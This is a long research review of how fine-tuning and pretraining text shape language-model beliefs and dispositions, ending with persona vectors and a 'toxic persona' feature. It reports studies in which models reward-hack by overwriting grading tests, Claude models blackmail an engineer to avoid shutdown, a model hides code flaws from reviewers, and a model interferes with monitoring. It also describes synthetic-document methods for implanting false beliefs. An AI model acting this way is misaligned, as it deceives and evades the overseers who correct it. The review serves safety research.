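| Prose about security holes, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions in fiction and news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warning gave essentially no protection, because a model learns what text follows a context and not why that text is there. The evidence is thin, since all six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per version. The difference between warned and unwarned code would then be two outputs, and the rise after prose alone would be five. The study could easily have missed a warning that lowered the rate by 20 points.

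Every output of the model trained on warnings included the warning. The model had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then the code, which is bad programming but isn't quite the same as recommending the code. The historical equivalent would be a model that quotes and condemns a propaganda leaflet whenever it mentions one.

A larger experiment suggests the same for factual claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treat a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In one variant, each document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. In another, the notice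 also explained which parts were untrue.

These notices weakened the model's belief only in the absurd claims. They made little or no difference for the plausible ones, although the model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy when asked. Apparently it didn't use the notices while learning. Berglund and colleagues had earlier found that models learn to favour the more reliable of two sources, but those sources contradicted each other, so the model had another account to prefer.

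This is a problem for historical text because the most damaging slanders are usually believable, such as the claim that the villagers were hiding weapons. Correcting these slanders in a footnote may have the least effect, even though they most need correcting.

Slocum and colleagues found one frame that did keep the model from adopting false claims. They put the claims in a standing instruction, labelled them false, told the model to pretend they were true, and trained it on conversations in which it did so. When they removed the instruction, the model did not believe any of the claims. Telling it to pretend at the top of a document helped less, and disclaimers in conversations without the pretence again worked only for absurd claims. The researchers suggest that training the model to pretend changes the part of it that plays roles and leaves its ordinary beliefs unchanged.

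### Making bad behaviour less surprising

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to behaviour. They added an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training data, then removed it for the test. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

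The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", GPT-4.1 could learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly hostile. The method even worked on a dataset that had produced some misaligned answers despite containing nothing harmful. In that dataset, the assistant professes odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos.

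The proposed mechanism is that training changes a model less when the text is less surprising. In the simplest case, a reply either shows a trait or doesn't. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the trait and *z* is the logarithm of its odds, a training example that shows the trait pushes *z* upward in proportion to

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant would give a malicious reply 2% of the time without an instruction and 90% of the time when told to be evil. The push toward that reply is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. The instruction already accounts for nearly all the malice, so there is little pressure on the model to become more malicious in general.

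Several results support this. A placebo instruction, which resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code, gave no protection. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found that the more strongly an instruction elicits a behaviour before training, the better it protects against learning that behaviour. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then protected the model from learning Spanish in general. A similar association between the name Alice and capital letters worked less well, so the method isn't fully predictable.

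By this logic, a title page reading "Memoirs of a slave trader" might offer some protection because it makes contempt more predictable to the model, but nobody has tested this.

### When the frame comes back

In some models, the protection weakens when later prompts use a similar frame. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests with the insecure code that a user requests for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing material for a class, an average of 7.1% of answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%.

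In their other example, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a later question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the test had no instruction, nine of ten models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the original instruction, those nine did so nearly every time. Models also claimed to be Hitler quite often when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

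A different instruction, to answer as a well-known 20th-century person might, was safer because it suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar wording brought it back. Still, a developer who frames a perpetrator's voice as role-play may confine it to role-play without removing it. Someone who later asks for help with a historical drama could then get more of that voice than they wanted.

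O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they taught a model about a specially marked testing mode before fine-tuning. Every instruction that mentioned the mark raised the rate of misaligned answers, and instructions saying that the model was *not* in the testing mode often did too. The model had linked the misaligned behaviour to the mark more than to the meaning of the instruction.

### Rewriting the text

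Developers can also replace the harmful text with a version that explains it. Maini and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsafe web pages as podcasts, classroom lectures and other educational formats, producing over 100 billion tokens. With the rewritten pages, 33.6% of harmful requests succeeded. Adding examples of refusals, created from the worst pages, lowered the rate to 25.1%, and then adding essays on why the behaviour is wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Because each material was added to the previous ones, the figures don't show what each would do alone. The effect also depends on when the rewritten text starts, as the experiments on training order found.

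This is the most thorough kind of framing, but it also changes the content. One of their examples starts from the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, which says such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that "some people" did hurtful things because of racism and a lack of understanding. The opening of the conversation omits the date, the place and the souvenirs, and adds trees that the caption doesn't mention.

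The detail about souvenirs is the caption's strongest evidence about ordinary people, because it shows that some of them bought mementos of the cruelty. Replacing it with "some people" makes the text gentler, but also makes humanity look better than is accurate. A model trained on such rewrites might have a better outlook partly because it had learned a softened history. The safety tests couldn't detect this because they measured only whether the model complied with harmful requests.

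### Why some frames work and others fail

Part of the conflict disappears if we separate a habit from what it implies about the speaker. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, but they mostly didn't learn the malice. Enkhbayar measured only whether the model wrote the flagged code, so a frame could fail to stop the code and still prevent a hostile persona.

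That can't be the whole answer, because the instruction about Spanish blocked a simple habit, and pretence blocked plain factual claims. Another difference is whether the model learns to write the frame or only to respond to it. In inoculation, the model is given the instruction and learns only the reply, so it mostly stops showing what it learned when the instruction is removed. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning itself, so at test time it could write the warning and then the code. Moving the warning into the user's request, and changing nothing else, would test this explanation.

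The disclaimers used by Slocum and colleagues are harder to explain. A model doesn't normally begin an answer about Roman concrete with a notice that the answer is synthetic. The longer disclaimers also summarised the false claims, which should have made the documents less surprising. These notices still didn't protect the model, which suggests that predictability isn't enough.

A notice that a document is untrue doesn't explain why a truthful speaker would say something false, and the document still sounds sincere. An instruction to pretend explains every false sentence without requiring the model to change its own beliefs. This fits the persona account, as does the weaker effect of pretence in documents, where no assistant is playing the part.

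So a frame seems to work best when it explains the words as a performance, comes from outside the text the model learns to write, and is absent when people later use the model. Ordinary historical documents rarely meet these conditions. In pretraining, for example, the model learns to predict an editor's preface as well as the memoir that follows. But it is unlikely to begin its advice about a babysitter with one, so a preface might still protect its general behaviour better than "DO NOT USE" protected Enkhbayar's code. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies of code, chemistry, golf and language, and no single experiment has tested all of it.

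### One massacre in four frames

Suppose soldiers kill 212 people in an invented village called Orvel. The table gives four versions of the event.

| Frame | Passage |
|---|---|
| Chronicle | On 3 March 1871 soldiers killed 212 people in Orvel. Neighbours had marked the doors. The road reopened the next day. |
| Elegy | On 3 March 1871 they murdered 212 of us in Orvel. Our own neighbours marked the doors. It was a crime, and nothing can excuse it. |
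| Perpetrator's memoir | On 3 March 1871 we cleared Orvel, 212 in all. They had hidden rifles in the school. Their neighbours marked the doors for us. Anyone in our place would have done the same. |
| Memoir with a note | *The author took part in the killings, and no rifles were ever found.* [The memoir follows unchanged.] |

All four would teach a model the date, the death toll and the part the neighbours played. The memoir would also teach it about the rifles. Going by the results for disclaimers, the editor's note might not prevent the model from learning this, because hidden rifles are believable. The note would be more likely to work against an implausible claim, such as that the villagers had caused an eclipse.

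The elegy has most of the features that strengthened concern for animals, including moral words, emotion and certainty, so it should best preserve a model's condemnation of the killing. This counts against the tone-drift theory, which predicts that the saddest text does the most harm. But the elegy also presents a betrayal as fact, so a model could learn from it both that massacres are wrong and that neighbours are dangerous, becoming more concerned for victims while trusting people less.

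The chronicle takes no position and is set in the past, so it should have the weakest effect per passage. Its last sentence could still imply that nobody much cared, and many passages this flat might weaken a model's condemnation, as procedural text did in the smaller of Brazilek and Dunn's models.

Only the memoir contains a general claim about human beings, that anyone would have done the same. This is the perpetrator's excuse, but it is also the sentence most likely to make a model cynical, because in Kumar and colleagues' experiments it was claims about people's motives that reduced trust. The note corrects what the memoir says about the rifles but does not address this claim. A better note would add that some soldiers refused to take part, if that was true, because this would give the model evidence against the claim as well as a warning about the memoir's author.

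None of the four is written as the assistant's own answer. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the memoir would have more influence if a developer turned it into the assistant's replies to the question "What happened at Orvel?", perhaps twice as much as a version presented as an example for study.

Researchers could test these predictions by writing accounts of 100 invented massacres in all four frames and fine-tuning a separate copy of a model on each frame. They would have to ask each copy separately about the rifles, whether the soldiers were guilty, and whether a stranger can be trusted. A copy trained on the annotated memoirs might believe what they say about the rifles, condemn the soldiers and distrust the stranger, and a single "misalignment" score would not show that combination.

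## Fine-tuning on synthetic documents that state a view

In the four passages about Orvel, only the perpetrator's last sentence makes a general claim about human beings. Synthetic-document fine-tuning lets researchers test the effect of such a claim by itself. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, and the researchers train another model on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, working at Anthropic, where earlier projects had used versions of it.

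### From a claim to a corpus

One of the researchers' false claims is that bakers should heat the oven to 450°F for a cake, instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences, so that the documents will agree with one another. They then list the key facts from this description. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, then proposes specific documents, writes them and revises them. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents as if they were ordinary web pages.

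Such narrow training can make a model bring up the claim where it isn't relevant. One model that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing in an equal amount of web text made this rarer, as did opening each document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to produce. An experiment on grim history would need the same precautions, because a model could mention massacres constantly without its outlook toward humanity having worsened.

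### Direct, indirect and adversarial questions

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. A later replication, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, argues that models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs, which makes choosing the tests the hardest part.

The most thorough tests are by Slocum and colleagues. To test the cake claim directly, they ask the model for the right oven temperature. Indirect tests give the model tasks that never mention the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. In the adversarial tests, the researchers tell the model that its recent training included something false and that it should reason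 from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and have Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims mostly passed all three kinds of test, apart from some of the most absurd ones, and the models often defended them with details from the invented background. Putting a claim in the model's instructions instead of training on it also affected answers to indirect questions, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Letting the trained models reason for longer made almost no difference. For example, a trained version of Qwen3 32B recalled that 350°F is common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F.

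The researchers also checked the models' activations for signs of belief. A simple classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements labelled most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter classifier distinguished many of them from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones.

A model that treats a claim as true in one context may reject it in another. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Wang and colleagues' model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when shown the true and false accounts side by side. In another experiment, they taught a model that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment, then instructed it to hide flaws in a user's code. The model sometimes added such comments, even though it could identify the claim as false when it reasoned about it.

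### Which claims take hold

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of Slocum and colleagues' tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

The researchers also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens. That is roughly 8 to 40 books of 100,000 words. Belief in absurd claims kept increasing with more documents. Repeating a smaller set worked well for plausible claims, but belief in the claim about "ignore" comments was only 50% when the model trained on 2,000 documents many times, compared with 80% when it trained on 40,000 once.

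With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, a wider range of document types and ideas barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to use the claim in indirect tasks. This fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that repeating a single wording was not enough.

To find out what makes a document effective, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones that contradicted the background, made the claim vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and making the claim more directly each helped a lot. Making the documents look realistic helped much less. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the model's belief on some tests. Attributing the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference, which is a reason to doubt that a respected historian's pessimism would affect a model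 more than a stranger's, at least when no other source disagrees.

A real archive is unlikely to be consistent or direct, which is another reason to expect it to have less effect per token. But real text isn't inherently weaker. Wang and colleagues found that their synthetic documents taught models about recent true events roughly as well as real web documents did, and sometimes better.

These experiments also concern facts. Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about values, and the claim that people are irredeemable is partly a value judgement. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies the method to an attitude, using synthetic documents to try to make Llama 3.1 8B more compassionate toward animals. It notes that these documents may be especially salient to the model because they come last. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or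 conservative conversations instead of documents. The political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected a task that measured gender bias.

### Documents that discuss cheating

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports the closest existing test of training a model on text that describes misconduct without demonstrating it. Reward hacking means scoring well by cheating, for example by making a broken program appear to pass its tests.

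The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In one, Claude always cheats when it gets the chance, and cheating is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the other, Claude never cheats, and following the user's intent is most efficient. Both sets discuss cheating at length, but neither contains an example of it. The first had about 150 million tokens and the second 92 million. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other for three passes.

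They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. The prompt included examples of good conduct. Another model judged whether each answer involved cheating and whether the private reasoning before it was about maximising reward.

| Measure | Before the documents | "Claude always cheats" | "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
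| Cheating, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Cheating, Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Claude Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents clearly changed behaviour, but not by much. After millions of words about how Claude always cheats, the largest model cheated in fewer than one task in ten, perhaps partly because the prompt included good examples. The results also varied with model size. The documents about cheating didn't increase cheating in the second-largest model, and those about honesty didn't reduce it in the smallest. Some criteria were also vague. For example, an answer could count as cheating for using pretentious language.

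More serious cheating stayed rare. Hu and colleagues trained the Haiku models to use the right answer format, without otherwise correcting their behaviour, and gave them programming problems along with the code that would grade their answers. The model trained on documents about cheating tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and the other models never succeeded.

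Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects. The researchers trained the models either on example conversations or with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, harmless and honest answers. Attempts to overwrite the test fell to about zero, and the increase in deception disappeared in all but one version, where deceptive reasoning was still 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary cheating remained after every kind of post-training, though some could be due to chance. Some models still adjusted their political answers to flatter the user. These effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after training on conversations. Developers normally use both, which would probably remove more of them.

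Another experiment suggests that post-training can hide an effect without removing it. The researchers took several models, some of which had been trained on documents about Claude cheating, and trained them all on helpful conversations. Afterward, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then trained them in an environment that rewarded cheating. Every model learned to cheat more, but those trained on the documents about Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

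Hu and colleagues' documents should affect a model's conduct more than an archive would, because they discuss Claude by name and appeared together at the end of pretraining. They raised cheating by only 3 to 4 points before post-training, so an archive is unlikely to have a large direct effect on a model's conduct.

### Stories and explanations in Claude's training

Developers now use the same method to improve their models. Tice and colleagues used it in research, with documents about well-behaved AIs, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at Anthropic. The researchers there wanted to explain why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests. In these fictional scenarios, an AI learns that a company plans to shut it down and discovers an engineer's affair. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter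 version of the account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not prepared it to act on its own. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in such stories, which most likely came from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a related scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misconduct in the tests.

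This supports the idea that Claude was relying on expectations from pretraining, but it doesn't show that science fiction was the source. Good stories could also counteract expectations learned from news, human villains or essays about AI risk. A direct test would remove only the science fiction from the pretraining data.

Training on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate kept falling as Anthropic enlarged the corpus to about 350 million tokens. The documents take the form of blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers. Some are neutral or critical of the constitution, but whenever Claude speaks in them, it behaves well.

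About 12,000 of the stories also describe the character's inner life, for example how an AI stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The researchers got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma. This suggests that, in historical text, an account of why a rescuer hid a neighbour could teach a model more than a bare record of the rescue.

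The documents' benefits lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and models that started out better remained better. The benefits may have lasted more than in OpenAI's experiment because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the conduct the documents describe, while OpenAI's later training left out safety.

Anthropic also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores don't show how much the documents contributed. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Anthropic has applied the newer methods to every model from Opus 4.5 onward, but together with other changes.

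The documents also didn't make the model fully identify with the character in them. Even Claude Opus 4.5's answers matched the constitution more or less closely depending on whether it was asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". So a model can learn a detailed account of someone's values without fully adopting them.

Wang and colleagues warn that implanting false beliefs may also make models trust people less, if the models come to expect that people routinely alter models' beliefs. They recommend using the technique cautiously outside research and telling a widely used model that it has been trained this way.

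### Beliefs that fail to guide later learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a case where a model passed the usual belief tests, but later training had the opposite effect from the one they intended. As with insecure code, models that learn to cheat on programming tests can become broadly misaligned, and an instruction that permits the cheating can prevent this. They tested whether training on documents beforehand could also prevent it.

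Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that present cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model endorsed this view when answering direct, indirect and adversarial questions, and judged its own cheating more favourably. The researchers then taught the model to cheat through reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests.

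The documents made the outcome worse. Four runs with the documents had combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the instruction scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Some of the increase in misalignment came before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more willing to interfere with a monitoring system. The difference between runs with and without the documents remained when the researchers excluded the test for this interference.

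In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents linked cheating to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave many more consequentialist reasons when answering ethical questions, but a model that learned to cheat without the documents didn't. Jose and Stastny suggest that it is fairly easy to create a new association with documents but harder to replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that models presumably learn in pretraining. Li and colleagues, in their work on model specs, had also used documents to create a new association, between a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values.

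The distinction is plausible, but it rests on one model and one set of programming problems. Ideas about cheating may also be unusually hard to change. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that a larger or more specific corpus might have worked.

If they are right, a claim about all of humanity could be harder to implant deeply than a slander about an obscure group, because it has to compete with most of the model's training text. That text may contain almost nothing about a small minority in a 19th-century province, so a few thousand hostile newspaper articles could supply most of what the model associates with that minority.

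Baines and colleagues also found that description alone has limits. Their charter for shipping dispatchers has seven rules. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. Training on the documents raised compliance with the two undemonstrated rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of dispatchers following those two rules with general descriptions.

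When reinforcement learning replaced the fine-tuning examples, one model quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the profitable ship. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), about 4,600 documents per belief were enough to change answers to direct questions, but the belief often did not appear in practical tasks.

### A test for beliefs about humanity

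The same method could test whether training on a bleak interpretation of history changes a model's view of people. Researchers would invent several hundred events like the massacre at Orvel, so that the model's earlier training wouldn't cover them, and write four sets of documents about them.

| Set | What a document about Orvel might contain |
|---|---|
| Irredeemable | Soldiers killed 212 people after neighbours marked the doors. Every age has its Orvel, because people never change. |
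| Rescue and reform | Soldiers killed 212 people after neighbours marked the doors. A miller hid 19 others, and the province later tried the officers. People can learn. |
| Events only | Soldiers killed 212 people after neighbours marked the doors. |
| Unrelated | The canal at Orvel carried 212 barges that spring. |

The "events only" set would show how descriptions of the massacres affect the model without a stated conclusion, and the canal documents would show the effect of further training alone. The second set adds both new facts and a hopeful conclusion, so either could explain its effect. The researchers could separate the two by writing a fifth set that includes the miller and the trial but still concludes that people never change.

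Ten thousand documents per set should be enough for a first attempt, provided the claims are plausible to the model. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 to generate 40,000 documents, so the four sets in the table would be cheap to generate. The researchers should start from a base model, train several copies on each set, and test every copy before and after the same post-training.

To show a changed belief, the copy trained on the "irredeemable" set would have to agree more often than the "events only" copy that people never change. It would also have to apply this view to new cases. For example, when asked how many of 100 households in an unfamiliar town would hide a persecuted neighbour, it should give a lower number than the "events only" copy. The difference should persist through a debate and a warning that the training contained falsehoods.

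Beliefs about other subjects should stay the same. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, beliefs implanted in a model with 3 billion parameters affected its answers to related questions but also changed its unrelated beliefs. Unrelated beliefs changed less in a model with 8 billion. If the bleak copy also predicts more bridge collapses, it has become gloomier in general, and the result is weak evidence about its view of people.

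**A changed disposition.** Lower trust isn't sufficient evidence, because it can follow sensibly from a changed belief. In the trust game, if the other player returns a share *s* of the tripled amount, the expected gain on each dollar sent is

$$g = 3s - 1$$

which is positive only when the other player returns more than a third. The table shows two ways in which a copy could come to send less, with invented numbers.

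| Copy | Expected share returned | Expected gain per dollar | Amount sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events only | 50% | $0.50 | $7 |
| Changed belief | 30% | −$0.10 | $1 |
| Changed disposition | 50% | $0.50 | $2 |

The second copy predicts a loss, so its caution makes sense. The third predicts the same return as the first but still withholds its money, as Kumar and colleagues' antisocial model did with users who had a good record. This could be risk aversion, so the researchers should also offer each copy the same bet with a machine. If the third copy sends the machine $7 and the person $2, the problem is its attitude to people.

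The same pattern should appear in tasks unrelated to money or history, such as explaining why Stephan kept quiet about his colleagues or answering a rude but harmless request. It should also persist after post-training. A copy that becomes hostile only when someone mentions Orvel has learned a response to that subject, which is much narrower than a disposition toward humanity.

A final test would look for effects that appear only after further training. The researchers would train all the copies on the same 1,000 loan refusals, in which every applicant has weak accounts and a suspicious story, so either reason would justify the refusal. They would then test the copies on applicants with strong accounts and odd but innocent stories. If the bleak copy refused these applicants more often than the other copies did, the documents would have changed what it learned from identical examples, even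 if it had seemed friendly before.

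## Measurements inside the model

Two copies of a model could both answer every question about people decently and still differ in a way that shows up only after further training. Researchers may be able to find the difference earlier by examining each copy's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

### How a persona vector works

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a now common method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes the steps. Researchers prompt a model to act out a trait, such as evil, and then its opposite. Another model scores each answer, and the researchers keep only coherent answers that clearly show what the prompt asked for. They average the activations at one layer over each answer, then subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait:

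$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of activations. A text with activations *h* has a score along that direction of

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model with two can show the arithmetic. Its first number rises with gloom and its second with contempt. Its activations average (5, 3) when it answers as a misanthrope and (2, −1) when it answers as a friendly person. Subtracting the second average from the first gives *v* = (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

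| Text | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers as a misanthrope | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Answers as a friendly person | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| Original model, neutral questions | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Same questions after training on the massacre archive | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Original model, pushed along *v* | (3.5, 2) | 3.7 |

The main uses of persona vectors are monitoring, steering and prediction. Monitoring compares a model's scores over time, and here the rise from 1.2 to 2.6 would be a warning sign. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it writes. *PERSONA* (2026) gives the usual formula, which replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the persona vector. The last row of the table uses an α of 0.5. If steering makes the answers more misanthropic, the vector's direction affects behaviour. Prediction scores a dataset by running it through the original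 model before any training.

### Predicting what a dataset will do

*Persona Vectors* reports a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a trait's vector and how strongly the model then shows that trait. This measurement comes after training, so it doesn't establish that scores taken beforehand can identify harmful data.

*Knowingly Wrong* tested whether scores taken before fine-tuning could predict misalignment, with mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. In maths, misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. The datasets' scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism also rose with the size of the errors, so ranking these datasets by their vector scores would have roughly matched their order by misalignment.

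The vectors failed on a harder comparison between two sets of answers that gave the same false outcome for each of 12 recent events. For the first set, the researchers instructed the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it. For the second, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They then removed the instructions and trained on the questions and answers alone. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but the vectors scored both sets about the same, so they detected that the data was false but not how much harm it would do. Ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2% of either set, although they caught 76 to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

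The models became most misaligned when they asserted the false outcome while their activations still favoured the true one. If a developer trains a modern model to repeat a slander in its own answers, an old slander that the model firmly disbelieves might therefore do more damage to its general behaviour than a plausible one that it comes to believe. The experiment used only questions and answers, so the pattern may not hold for documents.

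*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effects of fine-tuning without using activations. A language model read each dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly the data encouraged bad behaviour. The forecasting system combined these ratings with how common each kind of failure was and how often the target model already showed it. Given one case where fine-tuning had made a failure more common and one where it hadn't, the system ranked the two correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for the best language model asked directly. Removing the examples it flagged from ordinary training conversations improved multiple-choice results, but in open-ended audits the benefit was within the margin of error. The datasets had only about 1,000 examples each, and none of the tests involved pretraining.

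Historical text would be harder to screen because grim content and a hostile narrator often occur together. In the invented model, suppose an elegy for the victims has activations of 5 for gloom and −1 for contempt, while a perpetrator's cheerful memoir has 1 for gloom and 2 for contempt. Both score 2.2, so a filter based on this score would remove both or neither.

Researchers could correct the scores with a separate measure of gloom. Anthropic has extracted vectors for 171 emotions, including "brooding", from short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtracting the part of *v* that comes from gloom would give the elegy a score of −1 and the memoir a score of 2, though real directions are unlikely to separate so neatly. For now, a developer could use the scores to choose which documents a person should read first, but they are too crude for choosing which ones to delete.

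### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, starts from misaligned models rather than a trait chosen in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from the base version of GPT-4o.

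"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compares the activity of GPT-4o's features on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on nine harmful datasets. The researchers steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, and ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was the one they named "toxic persona". The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

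Raising this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When the researchers asked the steered model which historical events it would change, its answer was to expand colonialism in North America, enslave and execute many more native people, and make a fortune from furs. Lowering the feature nearly eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice.

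Several of the other nine features track sarcasm. One responds to long passages of satirical bad advice, and another to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Some of the misaligned answers may therefore come from a model playing a sarcastic adviser rather than from hatred of humanity.

### The passages that activate it

To interpret the toxic persona, the researchers searched a large collection of web text for the passages that activate it most. The paper includes three of these passages. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, also includes three, one of which appears in the paper.

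| Passage | Kind of text |
|---|---|
| Two German servicemen laugh about firing on a crowd in the English town of Ashford | Wartime transcript, with an editor's warning |
| Texas "reintroduces" slavery using German prisoners of war | Sardonic account of Texan history |
| Students hand out drink holders with a joke about rape | News report on awards for sexist remarks |
| A female character plots to trick Harry Potter into marriage | Fan fiction |
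| A man presents a system for seducing any woman | Fiction |

The transcript is the most direct link in this research between dark historical writing and a hostile persona. In it, a fighter pilot describes shooting at people listening to speeches in a market square and adds, "That was fun!" OpenAI labels the passage "Nazi war criminal".

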